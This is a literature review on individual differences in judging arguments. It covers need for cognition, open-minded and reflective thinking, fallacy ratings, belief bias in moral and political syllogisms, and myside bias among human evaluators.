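A better test keeps the promised outcome the same and weakens only the support for it. The Dutch researchers who analysed the exam arguments ran such an experiment with 60 students at the University of Nijmegen. All the students read that an oral exam would bring higher grades, better teaching and higher starting salaries. In the weak version, the university where grades rose had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, which could explain the rise. This version cited a teacher on the improvement in teaching, while the strong version cited the education ministry. Its evidence on salaries came from a single hotel and catering school, rather than the two universities cited in the strong version.

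Half the students read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year. According to the theory, this should have made them read closely and respond to the flaws. But even among these students, the strong version was no more persuasive than the weak one. The researchers had checked in pilot tests that readers could see the flaws, yet only 2 of the 302 thoughts students wrote down mentioned them.

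Each version had only 15 readers, so among the students facing the exam, the gap between the two versions had to be about three quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The 2 thoughts out of 302 are stronger evidence, although students may have noticed flaws without writing them down. The researchers varied motivation through personal relevance and didn't measure need for cognition, so the students who most enjoy thinking may have done better.

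In larger experiments, people respond to the quality of reasons, though not strongly. In one, 237 Americans and 231 Britons judged claims that earlier participants had found neither probable nor improbable, such as that computer games improve people's sense of direction. Good statistical evidence was a study in which 78 percent of 314 people had benefited, and poor evidence was one in which 35 percent of 46 people had. Other claims came with an endorsement from a professor in either the relevant field or an unrelated one. On a five-point scale, good evidence raised acceptance of a claim by 0.32 points and poor evidence by 0.15. The difference was clear among the British participants but not statistically significant among the Americans. When the researcher pooled these results with those of similar experiments, with 5,052 participants in all, the correlation between argument quality and acceptance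 was .20, so argument quality accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in acceptance.

The same experiment included a questionnaire on how much people enjoy working with numbers, a trait much like need for cognition but limited to one kind of thinking. Scores on it didn't predict how well people distinguished good statistical evidence from poor (the correlations were −.03 in the American sample and −.01 in the British one). A short measure of whether people understood which findings support a general claim was a better predictor, with correlations of .08 and .22, though only the British figure was statistically significant. This measure had an advantage because it used the same kinds of figures as the arguments. Each person's sensitivity score came from only four statistical arguments, so chance error could have hidden a modest effect of enjoyment. Still, one would expect this result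 if enjoying a kind of thinking is different from being good at it.

### Motivation without skill

Need for cognition should help most when a person could find the flaw but might not bother to look. Petty and Cacioppo compare a careful reader to a student who has prepared for an exam and thinks about every question. This student is more likely to be right than one who guesses from the position of the answers, but he can still reason badly. O'Keefe mentions that even people who think carefully can make the mistake of giving a single example more weight than statistics about many cases. An evaluator who enjoys thinking may therefore spend ten minutes on an essay about medical honesty and still give too much weight to one patient's story.

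Extra thought can even strengthen a bias. Briñol and Petty report that mood can bias the thoughts of people high in need for cognition. When these people read the case for one side and then the case for the other, they are also more likely than low scorers to form a view from the first and interpret the second in light of it. Anyone who asks them to compare two essays should therefore vary which comes first. Researchers have also found that high scorers are no less prone to myside bias than low scorers.

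The trait may matter less for evaluators than for the casual readers in persuasion experiments, because an evaluator's instructions already tell her to examine the reasoning. Schellens, Šorm and colleagues asked people without special training to explain why one argument was stronger than another and to rank arguments by strength. In interviews, they drew on general criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. The Nijmegen students hardly mentioned any flaws, but nobody had asked them to look for any. The two studies used different arguments, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a direct request to judge the reasons may give low scorers much of the motivation they lack. Need for cognition might still matter over a long session, as paid evaluators get tired or bored.

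Some of the trait's apparent benefit may also come from other traits that go with it. In a survey of 422 students, *Need For Cognition And Motivation Differentially Contribute To Student Performance* found that need for cognition was related to scores on the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests, but not to grades. A study that doesn't measure cognitive ability may therefore mistake some of the effect of ability for an effect of need for cognition. When researchers in Finland controlled for other traits, need for cognition no longer predicted how well people judged everyday arguments.

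## Reflection, open-mindedness and the detection of weak everyday arguments

People who enjoy thinking may still think badly, so researchers have also asked whether particular ways of thinking help people judge arguments. Cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking are both associated with better judgment of everyday arguments, but the associations are modest and depend heavily on whether people already agree with the conclusion.

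### Ability and open-mindedness on the Argument Evaluation Test

In two experiments published in 1998, Stanovich and West found that students' scores on the Argument Evaluation Test correlated with their SAT scores at .36 (about 180 students) and .37 (about 530 students). Cognitive ability therefore accounted for 13 to 14 percent of the variation in how closely students' ratings followed the experts'. Of two students picked at random, the one with the higher SAT score would judge Dale's replies better about 62 percent of the time. The true relationship is probably stronger, because university students span a narrow range of ability and scores on a 23-item test include chance error.

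Stanovich and West (1997) found that students with higher scores for actively open-minded thinking (AOT) gave more weight to argument quality, even when compared with students of equal cognitive ability. Cognitive ability tests therefore don't measure everything that matters for judging arguments. The argument test's scoring accounts for how harshly students rated the arguments and for any chance match between their opinions and the experts' ratings, so neither can explain this result.

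*Susceptibility to poor arguments* (Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen, 2024) reports that an earlier Finnish study with the same test gave similar results. Some aspects of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted sensitivity to argument quality, and people who trusted their intuition did worse. Need for cognition made no difference once the researchers had accounted for people's beliefs.

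Skill in logical reasoning may matter more than any of these dispositions. Wang (2013), in *Individual Difference and Debiasing Strategies in Thinking Biases and Attitude Polarization*, measured cognitive reflection, need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and logical reasoning. Logical reasoning best predicted how well people evaluated arguments and how good their own arguments were. Wang holds that training can improve this skill.

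### Fifty fallacies on five contested topics

Early studies often looked at one thinking style or added several together, so they couldn't show which mattered most. Marin and colleagues measured several separately. They recruited 1,325 Finnish adults, most with at least some higher education, and asked them to rate 50 fallacies from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). The fallacies concerned cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. There were five for each side of each topic: a personal attack, an appeal to nature, an appeal to ignorance, a circular argument and a slippery slope. The appeal to nature against nuclear power, for example, was that splitting atoms by force is unnatural.

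Participants also solved five cognitive reflection problems and filled in questionnaires on AOT, need for cognition, reliance on intuition and intellectual humility (the readiness to accept that one's views may be wrong). Eight further problems tested scientific reasoning. In one, a researcher finds that American states with larger parks have fewer endangered species, and the participant has to decide whether this shows that enlarging the parks would reduce the number. It doesn't, because states with large parks may differ from the others in many ways.

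Age and self-rated familiarity with argumentation explained 4.5 percent of the variation in people's average rating of the fallacies. Thinking styles and scientific reasoning explained a further 21 percent. The table gives a standardized coefficient for each trait. A coefficient of −.23 means a person one standard deviation higher on the trait rated the fallacies .23 standard deviations lower than someone who was otherwise the same. An asterisk marks coefficients that are not statistically significant.

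| Trait | All fallacies | Fallacies for one's own side | Fallacies for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | −.23 | −.26 | −.08 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −.22 | −.18 | −.17 |
| Cognitive reflection | −.10 | −.13 | .04* |
| Need for cognition | −.05* | .00* | −.10 |
| Reliance on intuition | .14 | .16 | .07 |
| Intellectual humility | .07 | .05* | .05* |

Scientific reasoning and actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were the best predictors of rejecting fallacies overall. Need for cognition added no predictive power, and low reliability doesn't explain this, since its questionnaire was the most reliable of the trait measures (.77). Scientific reasoning was the strongest predictor even though its test was the least reliable (.55), so its coefficient may understate its importance. But the researchers didn't measure intelligence, so cognitive ability may account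 for some of the apparent effect of scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection.

AOT's coefficient was about twice that of cognitive reflection. Its questionnaire was slightly more reliable than the reflection problems (.66 against .57), but not by enough to explain the gap. AOT had another advantage, because someone who has just agreed that people shouldn't ignore evidence may rate arguments more severely to be consistent, whereas solving a puzzle creates no such pressure.

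*Open-minded and reflective thinking predicts reasoning and meta-reasoning* (2024) also found that AOT predicted accuracy better than cognitive reflection did, and that AOT was the only disposition that predicted sensitivity to conflict between competing answers. The study measured susceptibility to biased reasoning rather than ratings of everyday arguments, so it supports the Finnish result only indirectly.

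Reflection and open-mindedness don't always go together. *Types of Analytic Thinkers* (2026) sorted people in three samples, the largest of 2,484, by their scores on AOT, need for cognition and the CRT. One group was high on all three, another was high on AOT and need for cognition but not on the CRT, and a third was high only on the CRT. On outcomes such as susceptibility to misinformation and belief in conspiracies, the first two groups had the good results expected of analytic thinkers, but the third didn't. The researchers therefore advise against adding the three measures together. A person who solves the bat-and-ball problem but sees no need to consider opposing evidence may not be a good judge of arguments.

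Surprisingly, intellectual humility on its own was only very weakly associated with rejecting fallacies, and once the researchers controlled for the other traits, humble people were slightly more accepting of them. Perhaps people who think they may be wrong give bad arguments the benefit of the doubt. In an earlier American study, humble people were more sensitive to the quality of an essay in favour of dental flossing, but this didn't hold among people who already flossed.

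Some fallacies were much easier to spot than others. Personal attacks got an average rating of 1.71, appeals to nature 2.19, circular arguments 2.41, appeals to ignorance 2.61 and slippery slopes 2.67. The traits were most consistently related to ratings of personal attacks and appeals to nature. Marin and colleagues suggest that readers can learn to recognize these two because they look much the same on any topic. To judge a slippery slope, readers need to know how likely the predicted consequence is, and they can't get that knowledge from a thinking style.

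### When the argument supports one's own side

Participants rated fallacies supporting their own side 2.63 on average and those supporting the other side 1.98, even though they had been told to be objective and consider only the quality of the justifications.

Marin and colleagues then analysed each side of each topic separately. On average, people's attitudes explained 21.0 percent of the variation in ratings, while the traits, together with their interaction with attitudes, explained 7.4 percent. The earlier figure of 21 percent for the traits concerned each person's average rating across both sides. The effect of attitude largely cancels out in that average, because a supporter of legal cannabis, for example, rates the fallacies for legalization higher and those against it lower. The average also covers 50 ratings rather than five, so it contains less chance error. The 7.4 percent figure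 is the better guide to how someone rates an essay that argues for one conclusion.

That figure may be a little too low. The researchers entered attitudes into the analysis before the traits, which credited attitudes with any variation that both could explain. The two overlapped somewhat, because people who scored high on the traits tended to view the five topics more favourably. Still, attitudes explained more of the variation than the traits did in nine of the ten sets. The exception was the set of fallacies in favour of nuclear power, which even supporters of nuclear power didn't find very tempting. There, attitudes explained 3.9 percent of the variation and the traits 16.4 percent.

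The researchers combined scientific reasoning, actively open-minded thinking, cognitive reflection and low reliance on intuition into one score. On average, this score correlated −.39 with acceptance of fallacies that supported a person's own side and −.11 with acceptance of fallacies that supported the other side. If two people with the same view on euthanasia rated bad arguments for that view, the one with the higher score would be less accepting about 63 percent of the time. For bad arguments against their view, the figure would be 54 percent, barely better than chance.

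Marin and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to a floor effect. They argue that people already rate opposing fallacies so low that better thinkers have little room to rate them lower. Their own figures suggest this is at most part of the explanation. The average rating of 1.98 was more than two standard deviations above the bottom of the scale. Ratings of opposing fallacies did vary less than ratings of aligned ones (a standard deviation of .41 against .55), which weakens correlations, but a standard correction for this raises −.11 only to about −.15, still far from −.39. AOT also predicted ratings of opposing fallacies almost as well as ratings of aligned ones, which it should not have done if a simple floor effect had left no room for differences. There could still be a floor on individual items, however, because a person who rates half the fallacies 1 and half of them 3 has an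 average of 2.

A more likely explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that people need little skill to reject an argument they dislike. A doctor who believes in telling patients about mistakes will look for faults in an essay against it, whether or not she is generally reflective. If the essay supports her view, she has no such motive, so it matters whether she habitually checks arguments. If this explanation is right, the traits would still make little difference to ratings of fallacious arguments against a reader's view, even if the scale allowed lower ratings.

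### Stricter or more sensitive?

The results leave out participants' ratings of the strong arguments, so people who scored high on the traits may simply have been stricter about all arguments. This is a serious possibility for AOT, because open-minded people gave lower ratings to fallacies on both sides by about the same amount. Either greater sensitivity to quality or general strictness could produce that pattern.

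Strictness alone doesn't explain the results for scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection as well, because a strict rater would give lower ratings to arguments on both sides. People who did well on these tests mainly gave lower ratings to fallacies on their own side. They may have seen the flaws, or they may have tried to be fair by marking down everything they agreed with, including good arguments. Comparing their ratings of strong and weak arguments could help to distinguish these explanations. If scientific reasoning makes people more sensitive to argument quality, those who are good at it should show a larger gap between the two ratings for their own side.

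In a Swedish experiment with 1,217 people, some participants learned to ask critical questions, such as whether an expert is speaking about their own field, and received reminders as they rated three strong and three weak arguments. A weak argument might cite an anthropologist on prison sentences where the strong version cited a criminologist. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without instructions gave the weak arguments 48 on average and the strong ones 62, while those given instructions and reminders gave them 40 and 58. The gap between strong and weak therefore grew by 4 points, from 14 to 18. Scoring only the weak arguments would have shown an improvement of 8 points, half of which was strictness, since ratings of the strong arguments also fell by 4.

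The stronger evidence that AOT predicts sensitivity therefore comes from the Argument Evaluation Test, which removes leniency from the score. The Finnish study directly compares several traits, but only in how they relate to accepting bad arguments, not to telling them from good ones.

### One ability across types of argument

A person might be good at spotting false experts but poor at judging predictions. If so, a test that uses one type of argument would say little about how she judges another. Svedholm-Häkkinen, Hietanen and Baron (2024), in *Individual differences in argument strength discrimination*, examined this with 278 people from the general population in Finland. They used strong and weak arguments of four types, or schemes, which they chose to cover the main forms of everyday argument:

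- An argument from consequences recommends an action because of what it will lead to. Doctors should tell patients about mistakes because patients can then get the right treatment.
- An argument from analogy compares two cases. Pilots report their errors, so doctors should too.
- An argument from symptoms treats one thing as a sign of another. A surgeon avoids a patient's questions, so something must have gone wrong.
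- An argument from authority relies on what an expert believes.

People who were good at telling strong arguments from weak ones in one of the four types tended to be good at it in the other three, so a single score can describe their ability. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure the ability with a short test, but it may not extend to long essays in which several types of argument support one another.

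People who were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones scored higher on thinking dispositions that Svedholm-Häkkinen and colleagues describe as promoting the quality and quantity of thinking. They were also slightly better educated. Because the researchers scored the difference between strong and weak arguments, strictness is a less likely explanation here than in the larger Finnish study.

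Reliance on intuition was unrelated to discrimination, although it had predicted greater acceptance of fallacies in the larger study. Both results could occur if people who trust their intuition rate all arguments higher but are no worse at telling them apart. The results could also differ by chance, because a study of 278 people can easily miss a correlation as small as .14.

People who were better at judging arguments were also less overconfident, but part of this link may be arithmetic. Researchers usually calculate overconfidence by subtracting a person's actual score from the score she thinks she got, so low scorers tend to look overconfident. If people's guesses were unrelated to their performance and varied as much as their scores, overconfidence would correlate −.71 with actual scores on the same test. Self-assessment would then be useless for choosing good judges, because the guesses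 would contain no information about skill. Higher cognitive ability may not make people much less overconfident either, since Stanovich and West found that it had almost no relationship with overconfidence about general knowledge.

### Does good judgment need slow thought?

If fallacies work like the bat-and-ball problem, people should first feel drawn to them and then correct themselves. Researchers can look for this by tracking people's mouse movements as they choose between two answers on a screen. Someone who starts towards "strong" and then turns to "weak" has probably changed her mind. A rival theory holds that people can learn to recognize bad arguments so well that the right answer comes to mind at once. An experienced reader, for example, would see immediately that an actor in a white coat isn't a medical authority.

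Svedholm-Häkkinen and Kiikeri (2022), in *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy*, tested these theories with 58 volunteers. One of the fallacious arguments they used was that stroking cats relieves stress, so cat owners must be more easygoing than other people. They told participants either to go with their first impressions or to think carefully. Those told to think carefully took longer but didn't change their minds more often. When people answered correctly, they tended to move the mouse straight to the answer. When they answered incorrectly, they tended to veer towards the correct answer first, the reverse of what the correction theory predicts. But participants made few mistakes, so the evidence about how mistakes arise is limited.

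*On being drawn to different types of arguments* (2024) reports a later experiment with 249 people. It compared cases in which a participant's belief and the strength of the argument pointed to the same answer with cases in which they conflicted, such as a weak argument for something she believed. People made more mistakes when the two conflicted, but their correct answers in these cases took about as long as their mistakes and involved no more hesitation. If people had to overcome a first impression to answer correctly, their correct answers should have been slower.

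These results suggest that effort alone doesn't separate good judges from poor ones. Svedholm-Häkkinen and colleagues likewise found that people's ratings of their own mental effort were unrelated to how well they discriminated. That conclusion would also help explain why cognitive reflection, which is about correcting a first answer, only weakly predicted fallacy acceptance. But the results don't prove that good judges rely on intuition. People may have thought equally hard before giving right and wrong answers, with some using the time to find a flaw and others using it to justify what they already believed.

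Good judges may instead know what to look for. In a 2016 study that Münchow and colleagues describe, psychological scientists were better than first-year psychology students at judging informal arguments and detecting fallacies. Years of criticizing research may have taught them to notice missing evidence, but people who already reason well may also be more likely to become scientists. The Swedish experiment avoids this problem because it assigned the instructions at random. Its 4-point gain suggests a brief lesson helps slightly.

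Most of these experiments used arguments of a sentence or two. An evaluator who reads an essay on medical honesty may have to notice that a claim in the last paragraph contradicts one in the first, or that the author has dropped a serious objection. She probably can't do this without slow, deliberate reading, so the mouse-tracking results don't justify hurrying evaluators.

### Numeracy and arguments in words

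There is very little direct evidence on whether numeracy helps people judge arguments that contain no numbers. Marin and colleagues didn't measure numerical ability, and they say future studies need to measure it alongside verbal ability, thinking styles and scientific reasoning. Stanovich and West used total SAT scores, which combine mathematics with verbal skills, so their correlations of .36 and .37 don't isolate numerical skill.

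The indirect evidence is mixed. Numerate people tend to do well on the CRT and on intelligence tests, and both cognitive reflection and cognitive ability go with better judgment of everyday arguments. Numeracy may therefore correlate with sensitivity to argument quality even if skill with numbers plays no part in judging verbal arguments. But cognitive reflection contributed little once the Finnish researchers had controlled for other traits. Scientific reasoning was a much better predictor, but the problems used to test it involve concepts such as control groups and confounding variables, which a person can understand without being quick at percentages. To find out whether numeracy matters in its own right, researchers would have to give the same people a numeracy test, an intelligence test and a set of strong and weak verbal arguments.

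## Belief bias in judging the validity of arguments with moral conclusions

Whether an argument is valid has a definite answer, whereas experts can disagree about how strong an everyday argument is. Researchers can therefore mark people's judgments of validity right or wrong, even when the conclusion is a disputed moral claim. They have found that people tend to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion and invalid if they don't, which is known as belief bias.

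### Four versions of one argument

The standard test uses syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Researchers tell participants to assume that the premises are true and to judge only whether the conclusion must follow. Each participant sees valid and invalid arguments, some for conclusions she believes and some for conclusions she rejects. A matched set of four might look like this for someone who thinks doctors must never cover up their mistakes:

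| | Conclusion she believes | Conclusion she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All cover-ups are trebs. All trebs are wrong. So all cover-ups are wrong. | All cover-ups are trebs. All trebs are acceptable. So all cover-ups are acceptable. |
| Invalid | All wrong acts are trebs. All trebs are cover-ups. So all cover-ups are wrong. | All acceptable acts are trebs. All trebs are cover-ups. So all cover-ups are acceptable. |

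"Treb" is a made-up word, so she can't dismiss any premise as false. The premises of the first invalid argument imply only that all wrong acts are cover-ups. It doesn't follow that all cover-ups are wrong, just as the fact that all dogs are animals doesn't make all animals dogs.

In the top left and bottom right cells, she can get the right answer just by asking whether she agrees with the conclusion. In the other two, the conflict cells, that would give her the wrong answer, because she has to accept a valid argument for something she rejects or reject an invalid argument for something she believes. If she makes more mistakes in the conflict cells, she shows belief bias. For a person who thinks cover-ups are acceptable, the two columns swap, so researchers can give both people the same arguments and use the same answer key.

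Researchers need all four cells because people say "valid" too often whatever the topic. Even when the conclusions are about a neutral topic such as birds, people usually judge most valid syllogisms correctly and many invalid ones incorrectly.

### Errors on both political sides

In one experiment from *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2023), 439 Americans judged 12 syllogisms on abortion, the death penalty, gun control and other disputed issues, mixed with 12 on neutral topics. One valid argument concluded that all abortions are a personal choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people at each end of the political scale.

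| | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, for their own side | 87% | 91% |
| Valid, for the other side | 74% | 74% |
| Invalid, for their own side | 40% | 40% |
| Invalid, for the other side | 52% | 59% |

Liberals and conservatives were both wrong 43 percent of the time when an argument's validity conflicted with their beliefs about its conclusion. When there was no conflict, liberals were wrong about 31 percent of the time and conservatives 25 percent. The difference was therefore 18 points for conservatives and 12.5 for liberals. But in an earlier experiment with 192 people, it was 9 points for conservatives and 14.5 for liberals. Each of these groups had only 30 to 43 people, so neither result is good evidence that one side is more biased.

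Some of the neutral conclusions were plainly true and others plainly false, such as that steel hammers are soft. For these conclusions, the difference between conflict and no-conflict cells was about 23 points, so belief bias doesn't require a conviction that anyone wants to defend. Everyone knows that steel hammers are hard, while even a very liberal person may doubt some liberal conclusions, so this result doesn't mean that political beliefs have less influence than neutral ones.

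Keller and colleagues offered half the participants 10 cents for each correct answer, which could double their pay. These participants averaged 16.3 correct answers on the 24 syllogisms, compared with 15.8 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bonus also didn't detectably reduce the bias. It should have discouraged people from giving wrong answers on purpose to support their side, so they probably did misjudge the arguments.

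Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, found belief bias in three American samples of 924, 1,489 and 1,109 people. In the second and third, they used more conversational arguments. In one argument, a judge thinks people have a right to kill any living thing that isn't a person. She also regards a fetus as a person, so she concludes that nobody has a right to kill a fetus. This is invalid because her first belief is only about things that are not persons, so it leaves open whether people may ever kill a person, for example in self-defence.

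Participants judged 73 percent of the formal syllogisms correctly, but only 53 and 56 percent of the conversational arguments, where guessing would give 50. Those who scored 53 percent had just practised on four arguments with feedback, and they still showed the bias. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether practice reduced the bias.

Gampa and colleagues warn against using their results to rank liberals and conservatives. In their third sample, conservatives agreed with the conservative conclusions more than the liberal ones by 1.48 points on the rating scale, while liberals favored the liberal conclusions by only 0.39 points. Conservatives could therefore have made more errors simply because their agreement differed more between these particular sets of conclusions.

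The bias also appears outside the United States. Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson tested a representative sample of 1,005 Swedes, who did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The effect was clearest on divisive issues such as asylum and climate change. In PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (2022), Aspernäs emphasizes that the researchers found flawed reasoning on both the left and the right.

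### Abortion and sexual violence

Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues gave 36 syllogisms, some neutral and some about abortion, to 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, most of them students. Jarrett (2018) reports in *"My-side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic* that the bias was modest and seemed stronger among people with more pro-life views. As with the American conservatives, this could reflect how strongly people felt about the conclusions. The bias was also larger among people who had studied logic. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that training may make people more confident in accepting arguments that suit them.

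Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra (2025), in *Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence*, found a much larger effect among 104 people, most of them young women. Half of the conclusions condemned sexual violence or defended its victims, for example by saying that rape victims are innocent. The other half excused sexual violence. The participants had fairly low sexism scores, so most presumably rejected the excuses.

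Participants correctly accepted 95 percent of the valid arguments against sexual violence but only 54 percent of the valid arguments excusing it. They correctly rejected 68 percent of the invalid arguments excusing it but only 27 percent of the invalid arguments against it. The error rate was about 59 percent, worse than chance, when an argument's validity conflicted with the moral acceptability of its conclusion, and 18 percent when the two agreed.

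Agreement with the particular conclusions predicted these errors, but scores on a general sexism questionnaire didn't. To find out whether raters' convictions are affecting their judgments, researchers should therefore ask them whether they agree with the exact claims they will be judging.

### Who resists the bias

Stanovich and West found in the 1990s that people with higher cognitive ability were better at resisting belief bias in syllogisms. *Better but still biased* (2015) examined whether this is due to ability itself or to a reflective style of thinking. About 180 Canadian students judged 64 syllogisms with conclusions such as "Some cats are not animals". The researchers measured reflective style with the Cognitive Reflection Test and other problems that have a tempting wrong answer. They measured ability with a vocabulary test and with number problems that have no tempting wrong answer.

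Ability and style each predicted how well students told valid arguments from invalid ones. When the researchers analysed both together, only style predicted how much more often students accepted believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. Reflective students favoured believable conclusions less, but they still judged arguments more accurately when the conclusions were unbelievable, apparently because disbelief prompted them to think harder. A reflective evaluator might likewise make fewer mistakes overall and still examine her opponents' arguments more carefully than her own side's.

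The benefit of reflection is less consistent with political conclusions. *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (2020) found that more reflective people performed better overall but were neither more nor less biased. In the Swedish study, more reflective people on the left did better on all types of syllogism. More reflective people on the right did better on neutral syllogisms and on those where the correct answer suited the left, but not on those where it suited the right. Reflection therefore seemed to reduce bias only on the right.

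Aslanov and colleagues found that reflection helped only with judgments of arguments excusing sexual violence, and more with valid arguments than invalid ones. It had no detectable effect on judgments of arguments against sexual violence, even though participants wrongly accepted 73 percent of the invalid ones. This exploratory result came from a small sample, but it gives little reason to expect that a high CRT score will stop someone from accepting a bad argument for a moral view she holds.

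There is less evidence about AOT. *Better but still biased* notes that questionnaires on AOT and need for cognition have predicted reasoning performance less well than the CRT and similar problems. This may be partly because syllogisms and CRT problems both have right answers, while questionnaires ask people to describe themselves. A weak correlation with AOT therefore wouldn't show that open-mindedness is unimportant.

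### Why the instructions matter

The results depend on the instruction to assume the premises and set one's beliefs aside. Without that instruction, it can be sensible to reject a valid argument because its conclusion is unbelievable. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false, so someone who is sure that cover-ups are wrong has reason to distrust any premises that imply the opposite. Rejecting the argument for this reason is a mistake only when the researcher asks whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true.

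The instruction also warns people that their beliefs may mislead them. More able people have more of the mental capacity needed to set a belief aside, but they have to realize they need to use it. This is probably why cognitive ability predicts resistance to belief bias in syllogisms but has a much weaker link with bias when people judge ordinary arguments without such a warning.

People may also misunderstand what "valid" means in these experiments. In one study, a subtle change to the instructions greatly improved accuracy, even among people trained in logic. Some apparent belief bias may therefore come from participants answering a different question from the one researchers intended.

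### Worse reasoning or a lower bar?

Psychologists agree that people say "valid" more often when they believe the conclusion, but dispute whether belief also affects how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. According to one long-standing theory, people accept believable conclusions without much thought and examine unbelievable ones closely, so they should be better at spotting invalid arguments for conclusions they reject. Alternatively, people may discriminate equally well in both cases but need less evidence to accept a conclusion they believe. In signal detection terms, the dispute is over whether belief changes d′ (sensitivity) or only c (leniency).

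In *The neural correlates of belief bias*, Rotello and Heit (2014) give acceptance rates from an earlier experiment they ran with Dube. The last three columns follow from those rates.

| Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 | 0.00 |

People were far more lenient towards conclusions they believed, as the clear difference in c shows. The researchers' full analysis found no effect of belief on discrimination. The gap suggests that people were much better at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but the two values of d′ are closer together.

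However, d′ is a fair measure only if people's impressions follow the bell curves assumed in signal detection theory. To test this, researchers also ask participants how confident they are, which gives a scale from "sure it's invalid" to "sure it's valid". They first count only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances, then add the next most confident, and so on. At each step, they plot the share of valid arguments accepted against the share of invalid ones accepted. The line through these points is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

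The better people discriminate between valid and invalid arguments, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where they accept every valid argument and no invalid ones. If belief changes discrimination, believable and unbelievable conclusions produce different curves. If it changes only leniency, they share a curve, and the points for believable conclusions lie further up and to the right.

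Dube, Rotello and Heit reported in 2010 that the curves plotting acceptance of valid arguments against acceptance of invalid ones were bent, and that the believability of a conclusion changed only how readily people called an argument valid. On a bent curve, the gap between the two acceptance rates varies with this leniency even when people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well, so earlier researchers who relied on the gap could have mistaken a change in leniency for a change in reasoning. Critics replied that the line is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", which would make comparing gaps legitimate.

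Later work mostly supports the leniency account. A reanalysis of 22 studies that had collected confidence ratings, with 993 participants in all, found that belief had no general effect on how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, though the effect varied with reasoning ability. Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. The effect was clearer in people of higher cognitive ability, which is consistent with the later finding that reflective students think harder about conclusions they disbelieve.

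The experiments on moral and political conclusions also point mainly to leniency. In Gampa and colleagues' first study, political ideology changed the odds of calling an argument sound by almost the same factor for valid and invalid arguments. In the study on sexual violence, participants accepted conclusions condemning it 41 percentage points more often than conclusions excusing it, among both valid and invalid arguments. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was therefore about 22 points for both kinds of conclusion. Converting the rates to d′ gives about 1.1 for conclusions they presumably believed and 0.6 for the others, so there is no sign that they reasoned better about the ones they rejected.

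Comparing error rates in conflict and no-conflict cells can't settle the dispute. Rotello and Heit show that this comparison depends only on how often people say "valid":

accuracy without conflict − accuracy with conflict = share of believable conclusions accepted − share of unbelievable conclusions accepted

In the table, accuracy is 77 percent without conflict and 53.5 percent with it. This 23.5-point difference equals the difference between the acceptance rates for believable conclusions (73.5 percent) and unbelievable ones (50 percent). The differences of 12.5 and 18 points in Keller and colleagues' experiment therefore measure how much more readily liberals and conservatives accepted their own side's conclusions. They don't show that either group had become worse at logic.

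An evaluator who holds her own side to a lower standard still has a serious fault, because she accepts bad essays that she agrees with. But researchers may be able to avoid this by having her compare arguments. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms side by side and chose the valid one. The first two experiments found no belief bias. Similarly, if two essays argue for the same conclusion, an evaluator's agreement with that conclusion gives her no reason to favour either essay. Comparing them wouldn't help if they reached opposite conclusions.

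### Valid arguments and good moral arguments

A test of validity can be fair to people on both sides of a moral dispute. The syllogisms about trebs include one valid argument that cover-ups are wrong and another that they are acceptable. A rater can accept both as valid, and researchers can score her answers, without deciding which conclusion is true.

But few real moral arguments are valid, even among strong ones such as the argument that patients need to know about a mistake to get treatment for its effects. A rater who applied the standard of the syllogism test would reject this argument along with the slippery slopes and personal attacks.

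Adding the premise that doctors must always tell patients whatever they need to know to get treatment would make the argument valid. The difficult question would then be whether that premise is true, which the argument's validity doesn't determine.

A high score on syllogisms also does not show that someone will notice when a valid argument rests on a false premise, such as the premise that doctors should do whatever most patients want. Noticing a false premise requires the knowledge and moral judgment that test-takers are told to set aside when they judge syllogisms.

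Performance on syllogisms may also understate how much people's convictions affect their judgement of other kinds of argument. Massolo and Traversi (2024), in *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation*, asked 138 people to judge both formal and informal arguments. Participants favoured their own side in both tasks, but significantly more in the informal one.

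## Myside bias and its weak link to cognitive ability

When people evaluate everyday arguments, they rate the ones they agree with higher. This myside bias can affect their ratings more than the quality of the argument does. Most studies have found that cognitive ability doesn't help people resist myside bias, although it does help them resist belief bias in syllogisms.

### How large the bias is

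Deans-Browne and Singmann measured the bias in three experiments, published in *Cognition* in 2025. Americans first rated how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. Good arguments gave relevant statistics or causes, such as a US gun homicide rate 25 times the average of 22 other rich countries. Bad arguments restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

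Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that people rated the good arguments higher, but agreement with the conclusion affected the ratings about three times as much as quality did. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. This didn't change the result, so drawing attention to people's beliefs didn't cause the bias.

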